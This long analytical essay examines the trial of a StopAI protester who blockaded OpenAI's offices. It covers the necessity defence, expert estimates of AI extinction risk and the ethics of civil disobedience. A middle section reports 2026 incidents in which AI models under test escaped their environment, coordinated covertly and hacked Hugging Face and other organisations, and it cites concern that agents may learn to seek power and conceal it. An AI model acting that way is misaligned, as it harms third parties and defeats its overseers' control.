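Hsiung's appeal partly succeeded, in a way that might have mattered to Kaufmyn. The Court of Appeal reversed his convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn was also charged with. The court held that the trial judge should have let him argue that he sincerely, though wrongly, believed necessity made his actions legal, and had "erroneously limited his presentation of evidence" on this point, according to KRCB.

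Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, but some crimes require a particular purpose beyond the act itself, such as an intention to interfere with a lawful business. A sincere mistake about the law can sometimes show that the defendant lacked that purpose. Hsiung had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plans were lawful, which was evidence that he believed they were. The court left it to later proceedings to decide whether he had relied on those opinions in good faith.

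California's Attorney General attacked the ruling, and Daily Journal quotes his office as warning that it would turn "a defendant's own moral code" into a defence. That seems overstated, because the belief has to be about what the law permits. The ruling does not help a person who thinks trespass is right but knows it is illegal. But activists who talk constantly about a right of necessity may come to believe they have one, and a jury would have to decide whether they were mistaken about the law or disagreed with it. Simpson, writing for farm owners, argued that a legal opinion written to produce the desired answer would be poor evidence of good faith.

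Reichstadter's speech at OpenAI's door would have been useful evidence for such a defence, at least for him, since he claimed a "right of necessity" just before he locked the chain. There is no public report that Kaufmyn's lawyer tried this defence, or that Kaufmyn had taken legal advice before the protest. At most, it might have defeated the section 602(k) charge. It probably would not have helped with the charge of refusing to disperse, because that offence requires no purpose beyond staying put.

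### Altman's subpoena

The defence wanted Altman in court to support its claim about the danger. The man who interrupted his talk with Steve Kerr in November 2025 to serve him a subpoena worked for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Quartz reports that a spokesperson told the news site SFGate that investigators had already tried to serve the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. By this account, the office was doing routine work and approached Altman on stage as a last resort, though the scene looked like a StopAI stunt.

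Quartz wrote that Altman was now required to testify, but his lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and in December a court quashed the subpoena. When the trial began, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her team hoped to issue it again. She said calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence, but he never testified.

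No published report gives the court's reasons, but they are easy to guess. A criminal defendant has a constitutional right to call witnesses whose evidence is relevant. Altman doesn't appear to have seen the blockade, and his opinion of AI risk had no bearing on whether Kaufmyn had trespassed. That opinion could matter only to a necessity defence, which no judge had yet agreed to put to the jury. Even if one had, the defence could have tried to use his published remarks, instead of his testimony, to explain why Kaufmyn was afraid.

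Altman's testimony might not have helped Kaufmyn much. He would presumably have repeated that advanced AI carries serious risks and that OpenAI was working to reduce them. The first point would have supported her claim that her fear was reasonable, but he was very unlikely to tell the jury that she had no lawful alternative to sitting in front of his door.

### What Russell told the jury

Stuart Russell was the defence's most important known witness, but news reports describe his evidence only briefly. IBTimes UK reported that he argued companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees if they continue to develop more capable AI. A second IBTimes UK article says he explained how difficult it is to guarantee that future systems will be safe. Neither article suggests that he endorsed the blockade, and the first notes that researchers' support for Kaufmyn's position does not amount to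 support for her tactics.

This evidence was useful because a professor with Russell's reputation could persuade jurors that Kaufmyn was not a crank and that informed people also fear AI. But his argument, as reported, was about what developers ought to prove before they build something. A jury could accept that OpenAI should have to prove its systems safe and still doubt that there was an emergency on 22 February 2025, or that a padlock was a necessary response to it.

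Russell later commented that it was more unreasonable to let the companies carry on. That is easy to agree with as a judgment about public policy, but OpenAI was not on trial, and a defendant cannot prove necessity by showing that somebody else has behaved worse.

### What the jury decided

It is not publicly known whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. He had not decided when the trial opened, and Kaufmyn guessed that the case would take ten days if he allowed the defence and less if he didn't. IBTimes UK later wrote that the jury had rejected her argument that her actions were necessary, and ynet wrote that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. Both reports suggest that the jurors were able to consider the defence. But neither quotes the instructions, and journalists could easily describe any conviction this way after a defendant has talked about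 necessity for months.

Russell's testimony is better evidence that the judge didn't rule out the necessity defence from the start. His views on AI safety were relevant mainly to that defence, so a judge who had already ruled it out would probably not have let him testify. But the judge may still have refused to instruct the jury on necessity, as the Delta 5 judge did after admitting days of expert evidence.

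If Begert did withhold it, the verdict is almost no evidence of what the jurors thought of AI. They would have had to convict Kaufmyn once they found that she had committed the offences, even if they were all worried about superintelligence. Foley's praise for jurors who had followed "the governing law" would be consistent with this.

If the judge did give the instruction, the verdict is slightly more informative. A California jury must be unanimous to convict, so all twelve jurors must have concluded that Kaufmyn had failed to prove at least one of the six requirements, though they need not have agreed on which one. One juror might have thought the danger exaggerated, another that it was real but years away, and a third that she should have protested from the sidewalk or appealed to Congress. Because the defence can fail in so many ways, its rejection is very weak evidence of what jurors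 think about AI.

Kaufmyn therefore probably read too much into the verdict when she grieved that the jurors had not understood the danger. They may have understood it and convicted her anyway. StopAI had encouraged this misunderstanding by promising that ordinary jurors would be "asked about the extinction threat", when the judge could at most have instructed them to decide whether that threat excused her actions.

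Jenkins also read too much into the verdict. She said it sent a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety, but none of the four charges required the jury to find that Kaufmyn had endangered anyone. The jurors found that she had trespassed, joined an unlawful assembly, interfered with a business and stayed after a warning. According to her lawyer, the judge then threw out the interference finding.

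## How near the danger is and whether a blockade reduces it

Outside the courtroom, Kaufmyn's case for the blockade holds only if advanced AI threatens a catastrophe soon and blocking OpenAI's door makes that catastrophe less likely. StopAI's members say a lot about the danger and often talk as if it proved that the blockade helps.

In November 2025 Kaufmyn said that she and her co-defendants believed in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", KQED reported. That window runs from November 2026 to November 2028. Her claim is hard to disprove, because she didn't say how big a risk must be to count as credible, and extinction may not happen even if the risk is real. But many AI researchers have put figures on the danger, and some have put dates on it.

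### What researchers believed in February 2025

The largest body of evidence from before the blockade is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question was how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high figures. AI Impacts worded the question in four ways, according to its *FAQ*. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth.

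These answers support StopAI's claim that mainstream researchers take extinction seriously. They don't support Kaufmyn's dates, because the question had no deadline, so someone who expected a disaster in 2090 could still answer 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a median of 2061 from AI Impacts' surveys for when AI would exceed human performance. The median in the 2023 round was more than a decade earlier, but still much later than Kaufmyn's dates.

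The respondents may also have been unusually worried. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the doomers' point of view for granted. AI Impacts is right that its different wordings produced similar answers, but that wouldn't correct the bias if the people least interested in extinction ignored the invitation.

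Self-selection can greatly affect estimates of the danger. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median audience estimate was 40–60% before anyone had spoken. Kaufmyn says she learned about the threat at presentations, where the other people were probably much more frightened than the average AI researcher.

Kaufmyn could still have cited some eminent people who considered the risk serious. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The same year Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, according to Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023). Neither estimate included a date. So when Kaufmyn sat down at OpenAI's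 door, she had good authority for saying that AI posed a serious risk at some point, but much less for saying that the danger was within three years.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards. The models exploited flaws in OpenAI's research infrastructure and turned an internal package-management system into a message board, where they coordinated without human direction. Once on the internet, they found exposed Hugging Face credentials. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's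 production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack and suspected that a leading AI laboratory was behind it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Two of the organisations hadn't noticed. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

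OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the internet and told it that it wasn't. One Claude model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. Another stopped after identifying its target as real. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying it found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own".

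These incidents are good evidence that AI companies can lose control of their systems and be slow to notice. The models attacked computers because their testers had asked them to hack something, so the incidents are much weaker evidence that those systems will try to kill anyone. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but lacked two main steps: treating humans as obstacles and wanting to take over completely. Those missing steps are important, though few people would want to wait for a test that includes them.

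None of this could have influenced Kaufmyn in February 2025, because the earliest known incident happened eleven months later. The jurors couldn't have known about it either, because prosecutors announced her conviction six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

### The employees' letter

Within a week of that disclosure, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories say that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" that advance.

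The letter asks for preparations, not for a change of pace now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) slightly overstates the letter by presenting it as a call to slow down. The letter doesn't mention extinction, which Mowshowitz thinks helped it attract signatures. Altman said on a podcast that same week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". StopAI can fairly say that people inside the companies now share more of its fear, but they have not adopted its demand for a permanent ban.

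### The estimates of late 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September prompted several of his peers to put figures on the danger. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment, or making AI systems follow human values. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Christiano gave his, also in September, in *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site.

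| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | About 3% | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | L.A. Times |
| Irving | Human extinction | Not stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Williams | Human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
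| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* |

The estimates vary very widely, partly because the questions differ. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody intervenes, and Christiano's figures include futures in which people lose control of AI but survive. These people are also not a random sample, since researchers who think the risk is negligible seldom say so publicly after a colleague resigns.

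Christiano has thought about the problem for over a decade and is careful about what he claims. His September figures imply a risk of 4% in the first year and roughly 6% in each of the next two. He gives two main reasons. He thinks that once AI can do AI research by itself, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Companies also train their agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

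In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but he doesn't say that everyone would. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the odds of a takeover at about even. He hopes they won't, and he admits that no model or historical record can supply a reliable number.

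His three years end in November 2029, a year after Kaufmyn's date, but she no longer looks isolated. Her prediction that everyone may be dead by November 2028 is still more extreme than most of what the worried researchers have said.

### Why other researchers are less worried

A University College London survey gives a very different impression from the resignation letters. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their worries and found that existential risk was not what most of them worried about. This conflicts with the AI Impacts survey less than it seems to, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

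Some prominent sceptics dispute how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the probability below 0.01%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises his position as a belief that people won't build unfriendly AI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, expects AI to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse. But he sees no credible scenario in which it wipes out humanity in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report.

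Optimists also expect people to handle AI as they handled earlier threats, such as nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug, by fixing problems as they appear, the L.A. Times reports. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, since OpenAI found the cause, told the victim the next day and promised tighter controls. But this approach works only if people survive the first major problem, and OpenAI took eight days to notice this minor attack.

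Their other main argument is that even a very capable AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world, so people could stop it. That dependence is a serious obstacle to extinction within two years. Christiano replies that AI systems could gain power through hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons, and that shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. He may be right, but each route requires abilities that nobody has yet seen an AI use against a whole society.

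Field found that the experts he surveyed fall roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Many of the experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. That weakens the sceptics' authority somewhat, though people who know those ideas well often studied them because they already feared AI.

The evidence at the end of 2026 makes it reasonable to fear a catastrophe within a few years, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Extinction by Kaufmyn's date is even less likely.

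### Eight lives, saved or lost

Christiano and Kaufmyn expect the danger on similar timetables, but he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and she blocked the company's door. How near the danger is therefore isn't enough to judge which of them chose better.

Suppose that a protest lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. About 8 billion people are alive, so the protest saves eight lives in expectation, which means on average if the same gamble took place many times:

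8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

A protest that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, and one that raises it by the same amount loses eight. This is true whether the total risk is 5% or 50%.

The total risk does limit how much a protest can remove. If the risk is 0.01%, ending it altogether would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and at 5% it would save 400 million. A bigger risk may also make a protest more valuable if the protest removes a fixed share of the risk, but a protest that adds a fixed share would then do more harm. The size of the risk can't turn a harmful protest into a helpful one.

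The one-in-a-billion figure isn't absurd, though it seems chosen for convenience. If a ban on superintelligence would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, a blockade would have to raise the chance of a ban by only one in 50 million to reach it. A protest that made news in several countries might do that. It might also lower the chance by as much, by persuading a few legislators that only cranks want a ban. No experiment could detect a change that small.

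A protester who is unsure whether a blockade would help or backfire can try to weigh the two possibilities. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by one in a billion and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by as much, she can expect to save 1.6 lives. But if a backfire would do twice as much harm as a success would do good, she should expect to lose 1.6 lives at the same odds. She also has to compare the blockade with what else she could do that afternoon. A blockade expected to save eight lives would be the worse choice if marching on the sidewalk could be expected to save ten.

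With so many lives at stake, almost any invented figure for how much a blockade reduces the risk can outweigh a week in jail, a broken law or a day's lost work. The same reasoning would justify breaking up StopAI's protests. The calculation does show that Kaufmyn has to argue that the blockade reduced the risk, and there is little evidence that it did.

The blockade had almost no direct effect because the office was closed. The employees wrote in their letter that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which supports Yudkowsky's point that rivals would carry on if one company stopped. A halt at OpenAI could have lowered or raised the risk, depending on whether those rivals are more careful than OpenAI.

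The remaining way a blockade could reduce the danger is through publicity. Politicians and executives became more willing to talk about slowing AI in 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. But CNN's report on the employees' letter links the letter and Altman's remarks to the Hugging Face attack, and doesn't mention StopAI. The group may have helped make people more receptive, though OpenAI's own models seem to have advanced StopAI's cause far more than the blockade did. There is some experimental evidence on the separate question of whether blockades win over the public.

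Kaufmyn's short timetable counts against slow methods, which is supposed to favour a blockade over lobbying and elections. But a blockade is also slow if it works by attracting attention that then leads to a ban. Most of the foreign coverage of her protest appeared almost eighteen months after it, about half the longest time she thought humanity might have left.

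## When breaking the law in protest is morally justified

A protest can be morally right even if it fails in court and does nothing measurable about the danger. Most people think Rosa Parks was right to stay in her seat on a segregated bus, and would think so even if the boycott that followed had collapsed. Philosophers therefore consider more than results, including what the protesters object to, what else they have tried, how they behave and whether they face the consequences. Kaufmyn's case is strong on behaviour and facing the consequences, but weaker on the objection itself and the alternatives tried.

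### Rawls's definition

The American philosopher John Rawls defines civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or government policy. The definition appears in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) calls his account the "standard view". In Rawls's account, protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice by saying that society is violating principles it claims to hold, and they prove their sincerity by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences.

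The blockade fits most of this. StopAI warned the press, announced through a bullhorn what it was about to do, hurt nobody and waited for the police. Kaufmyn did not object to trespass law, but Rawls gives it as an example of a law people may break to present their case. He reasons that they sometimes cannot or should not break the law they oppose, as with committing treason to protest a harsh treason law. Kaufmyn had no law to disobey directly, because no law requires anyone to build superintelligence. American courts are much less tolerant of indirect protest than Rawls is.

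But Rawls was writing about a nearly just society whose constitution the protesters accept, while Kaufmyn says corporations run the world. Rawls would call someone who has given up on the system a militant. A militant thinks the majority's sense of justice is mistaken or powerless, and so may try to avoid punishment and force a change. Kaufmyn's conduct was more moderate than her politics. She turned up for trial, put her case to a jury and now hopes to win over the city's supervisors. Rawls accepts that militant action is sometimes justified, but he doesn't say when.

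He also distinguishes civil disobedience from "militant action and obstruction", and a chain on a door obstructs.

### Persuading OpenAI or forcing it

People can read the chain as an appeal to the public or as an attempt to stop OpenAI's work. Rawls allows only the appeal, writing that civil disobedience may "warn and admonish" but is "not itself a threat". Some philosophers think coercion has no place in civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes coercion as interfering with someone's choices to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't.

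StopAI gave people grounds to see its protest as either coercion or an appeal to the public. It had talked of halting AGI with repeated barricades, which is a coercive aim, but it also wanted attention and a jury trial. Chaining a closed office compelled almost nobody to do anything. The blockade had no hope of forcing OpenAI to stop, which makes it easier to defend as a fairly mild way of addressing the public.

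Martin Luther King thought protest could use both pressure and persuasion. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), written after his arrest for defying a court order against demonstrations, he says direct action should make a situation "so crisis-packed that it will inevitably open the door to negotiation". He later wrote that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. King would not have objected to the blockade merely because it pressured a company.

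King might have objected to the order in which StopAI did things. He lists four steps in a nonviolent campaign: establishing the facts, negotiating, "self-purification" and direct action. In Birmingham, shop owners promised to take down humiliating racial signs, and Black leaders suspended their demonstrations in return. The owners removed only a few signs and soon put them back. Before they began to demonstrate, the campaigners held workshops in which they asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back and could endure jail.

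StopAI did some of this. It collected the executives' own warnings, although it also published a 99% figure that its evidence didn't support. Its members expected arrest and stayed peaceful in February. But there is no public sign that it tried to negotiate with OpenAI first, and it's hard to see what the two could have agreed on. OpenAI couldn't grant a permanent global ban the way a shop owner can take down a sign, and the protesters' only other demand was that it shut down. They could have demanded something smaller, such as the public commitment to a pause that Stop the AI Race later sought from Anthropic.

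Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, permits more than Rawls does. Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report*, gave an opinion for the trials of two Canadian climate activists, and the court accepted parts of it as evidence. Brownlee doesn't require protesters to warn the authorities, because the police could then simply stop them. To be justified, on this account, civil disobedience needs:

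- a just cause, meaning a substantial injustice or an urgent threat to fundamental needs and rights;
- a lack of lawful alternatives that could work in time;
- "parsimony", meaning that the protesters do nothing more severe than the situation calls for.

Brownlee still defines civil disobedience as working through deliberation, not coercion, but counts roadblocks and sit-ins as common forms of it. In Brownlee's view, a blockade is most civil when the protesters avoid hindering the emergency services and move aside for their vehicles. The sit-in was therefore easier to defend than the chain, because people sitting in a doorway can stand up at once to let somebody through, while a padlocked chain stays in place until someone unlocks or cuts it. Kaufmyn apparently took part only in the sit-in, though she chose to sit in front of a door she knew was locked.

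Almost any crime, including an afternoon's blockade, is trivial beside human extinction, so that comparison rules out very little. A more useful test is whether a milder protest would have worked as well. StopAI's members could have sat in the doorway without the chain. They would probably still have been trespassing, and they might have had nearly as much publicity and the same chance to address a jury.

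### Pleading not guilty and going to jail

King wrote that people who break an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". Kaufmyn surrendered to serve her sentence, but she had pleaded not guilty, and she said she was not the one who should be in jail.

Whether this was inconsistent depends on what accepting punishment involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four possible requirements:

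1. submitting to arrest and prosecution;
2. pleading guilty;
3. offering no defence;
4. not complaining about the sentence.

Kaufmyn met only the first. The philosopher Candice Delmas, who co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry with Brownlee, thinks a civil disobedient has to meet only that one.

King's conduct supports Delmas. He appealed his contempt conviction for the Birmingham march to the US Supreme Court, lost in 1967 and served a few days in jail. Few people would say he evaded the penalty. The law that Kaufmyn broke also gave her the right to a trial, and she could use that right while respecting the law.

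Brownlee rejects the charge that a protester who pleads necessity is a hypocrite trying to escape punishment, because avoiding punishment is only a by-product of convincing a court that the act was defensible. A judge in Maine gave much lighter sentences to two protesters who had defended their sit-in against the Iraq War than to ten others who had pleaded no contest. By pleading guilty, Kaufmyn would also have given up the public hearing that StopAI had wanted from the start.

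The group's plans for an acquittal are harder to reconcile with Rawls. He values acceptance of punishment because it shows that protesters respect the law in general even while they break part of it. StopAI's hope that one acquittal would let it go on blocking doors suggests much less respect. Brownlee would be less troubled, because Gandhi and King also went on breaking the law after their arrests. There are no reports that Kaufmyn has gone back to OpenAI's door since her conviction.

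### A danger that experts dispute

Rawls thinks civil disobedience should normally target "substantial and clear injustice". Denying a minority the vote qualifies because everybody can see it. Tax policy usually doesn't, because people who judge it have to rely on economic theory, statistics and "plain hunch", so he leaves such disputes to ordinary politics. The risk from superintelligence is much more like tax policy than like denying a minority the vote, because it is invisible and informed people disagree enormously about its size.

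Peace campaigners faced the same difficulty in the early 1980s, when they blockaded bases to protest against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In 1983 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that civil disobedience over the missiles was very hard to justify, because the protesters were disputing a policy rather than defending a principle of justice. The missiles' supporters also wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they thought deterrence would do it. Dworkin challenged those who defended the protests to show how a workable theory could allow them. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, took up the challenge. AI executives can likewise share Kaufmyn's fear but disagree with her about how to reduce the danger. A protester who blocks the gate in such a dispute claims to have better judgement than the other side, which is harder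 to demonstrate than having better values.

Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, answered that the line between justice and policy is flimsy, and StopAI's own arguments support him. The group forecasts that AI will probably kill everyone, but it also argues that no company has a right to gamble with people's lives, which is roughly what Reichstadter said on hunger strike. The second argument is a claim about justice, and people can accept it without accepting the forecast. Nobody would let an airline fly a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, even if most engineers expected it to land. The claim is weaker if the risk is 0.01% or less, because people impose small risks on one another whenever they drive. It therefore still depends on an estimate of the danger, though a rough estimate is enough.

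StopAI can thus say that it was protesting against an injustice, though not one as clear as Rawls wanted. It is more likely to meet Brownlee's condition of a just cause, since extinction threatens people's fundamental needs more than anything else. But Brownlee was writing about climate change, on which scientists largely agree, so didn't have to say how likely a threat must be before it justifies breaking the law.

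Brownlee borrows a test for recognising urgent wrongs from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who lists three signs that later generations will condemn a practice: the arguments against it are already well known, its supporters appeal to tradition or human nature instead of giving a moral answer, and they avoid uncomfortable facts. AI development fits the first sign but fits the other two poorly, because the companies offer moral arguments, chiefly the good that AI could do, and their executives discuss the risk of extinction in public. The companies and their executives may be wrong or insincere, but a reasonable person could listen to both sides and remain unsure.

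### Whether lawful campaigning had failed

Rawls expects protesters to have tried lawful appeals in good faith first. They don't have to exhaust every legal option, since they could always make another appeal. It is enough that earlier efforts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic".

It was doubtful in February 2025 that legal appeals had failed. PauseAI had been campaigning for about two years. Governor Newsom had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but California's legislature had passed it, so some politicians could be persuaded. StopAI also often cited a poll as evidence that the public agreed with it, whereas Rawls had in mind a minority that could not get the majority to listen. If most people already agreed with StopAI, it needed to persuade politicians, and they did not work at OpenAI's offices.

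Kaufmyn has a better answer under Brownlee's version of last resort. Someone who throws bucket after bucket of water at a burning house may eventually put out the fire, but only after the house is gone. Brownlee calls such efforts relatively futile, and thinks lawful campaigning can be futile in the same way if a crisis grows faster than the campaign. Ordinary lobbying may have been relatively futile on Kaufmyn's timetable.

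King made a similar complaint about white moderates who told Black Americans to be patient, writing that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". But his urgency came from wrongs that people had already suffered for more than 340 years, whereas Kaufmyn's depended on a deadline that few experts accepted when she protested. Without that deadline, she has a much weaker case that there was no time left for lawful campaigning.

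The blockade may have been futile. Brownlee doesn't require a protest to succeed, but thinks it would be unconscionable to respond to a crisis with something one knows to be wholly futile. StopAI's best reply comes from one of Brownlee's own examples, in which a person who sees a child drowning should at the very least shout for help. Kaufmyn said that she went to jail to "sound the alarm". The blockade could reasonably be expected to do that, and most people would forgive someone who trespassed to raise an alarm they honestly believed in.

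The philosopher Bertrand Russell complained that people with unpopular views get little chance to make their case in the media unless they use sensational methods such as disobedience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is the best moral reason for Kaufmyn to have blocked the door instead of shouting from the sidewalk, as prosecutors would say she could have done. Since other ignored groups could use the same argument, Rawls wanted those with equally good claims to coordinate so that they didn't all break the law at once. That was not yet a practical problem in 2025, because so few people were blockading anything over AI.

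Delmas (2018) goes further than Brownlee, arguing in *A Duty to Resist* that people may have a duty to resist injustice, sometimes by covert or offensive means. One ground for this is the ordinary duty to rescue people in danger. If Delmas is right and Kaufmyn's fears were sound, people who shared those fears and took no action would need an excuse. But a duty to rescue requires doing something that helps. Delmas credits the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on buses across the South in 1961, with helping to persuade the federal government and part of the public. The Riders could demand that the government enforce existing federal law against the Southern states, whereas StopAI was asking for a new law.

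### The comparison with Rosa Parks

NDTV reports that David Krueger said Kaufmyn, "as the first person to go to jail over this", could "go down in history as the Rosa Parks of AI risk". It is far too early to say whether his prediction about her reputation was right.

Parts of the comparison are apt. Parks was an experienced activist, as Brownlee describes, though popular accounts sometimes portray her as just a tired passenger. She joined the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1943 and spent the next decade registering voters and seeking justice for Black victims of violence. Kaufmyn had also protested for decades before one small offence made her known. Both women broke the law without violence and stayed where they were until the police came.

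On 1 December 1955, Parks refused to give up her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, after the whites-only section had filled. She broke the rule she opposed, and her arrest showed what was wrong with it, because a white passenger could have kept the seat. Kaufmyn was arrested for blocking a doorway, which has no obvious connection to superintelligence, so she had to explain the link, and at her trial she needed a professor to help. Brownlee argues that indirect protest can be as justified as what Parks did, if it is restrained and a last resort. That may be so, but indirect protest is harder for the public to understand, which is a drawback in an act meant to communicate.

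Parks also belonged to a group that Alabama largely kept from voting. King called a law unjust if a majority imposed it on a minority that had no part in making it, or if the majority didn't obey it itself. California's trespass law applies to Sam Altman as much as to Kaufmyn, and both can vote. King, who had once been arrested for parading without a permit, accepted permit requirements but objected when officials used them to preserve segregation and suppress peaceful protest. Kaufmyn couldn't make that objection to the trespass charge, because the police had offered her the sidewalk as a place to protest. The stay-away order is closer to what King objected to, because it probably bars her from that sidewalk.

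Krueger's emphasis on Kaufmyn being the first is the weakest part of the comparison with Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin, who was 15, was arrested for keeping her seat on a Montgomery bus nine months before Parks was. Parks became famous largely because about 40,000 people then boycotted the city's buses for a year, and the Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation in 1956. Nothing like that has followed Kaufmyn's arrest. IBTimes UK reports that Kaufmyn herself has played down the comparison because her sentence was so short. Her reluctance is sensible, but her reason isn't quite right, since the court only fined Parks.

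### Whose estimate of the risk counts

Critics of civil disobedience say that a minority that loses the argument should not impose its view on everyone else. Some have called civil disobedience "blackmail" or "moral self-indulgence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The objection is especially serious when the dispute is over a risk. Some people believe that advanced AI will cure diseases and that every year of delay will lead to more deaths. If StopAI's own estimate of the risk entitles it to chain OpenAI's door, these people are entitled to do the same to StopAI.

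StopAI's supporters can reply that the companies already impose their estimate on everybody. Executives who admit that their product might cause a catastrophe have decided that the risk is worth taking, and nobody else can opt out. Brownlee adds that because powerful interests have "larger microphones", minorities need some leeway, particularly when they are "defending the very survival of our species".

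The reply is persuasive as a complaint about the companies. No electorate has voted to run the risk of extinction, and a legislature that hasn't banned something may never have considered it. The risk is also a far greater imposition than the blockade, which ended when somebody cut the chain, because an extinction could not be undone.

But if a company shouldn't decide this for everyone, StopAI shouldn't either. Its demand for a government ban is consistent with that principle, since governments would make the decision, but its hope of halting AGI with barricades is not. OpenAI at least works under laws that elected representatives can change.

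Philosophers also disagree about how far the right to take part in politics extends. Joseph Raz held that a liberal state's laws already protect that right adequately, so people there have no right to civil disobedience, although a particular act may still be justified. David Lefkowitz argues that democracies have to cut debates short to act, and that the losing side might have won with more time or money. He thinks the losers should be free to keep contesting the decision, through civil disobedience if necessary, provided they try to persuade and don't coerce. This argument fits a group as small and poor as StopAI, which faces one of the best-funded companies in the world.

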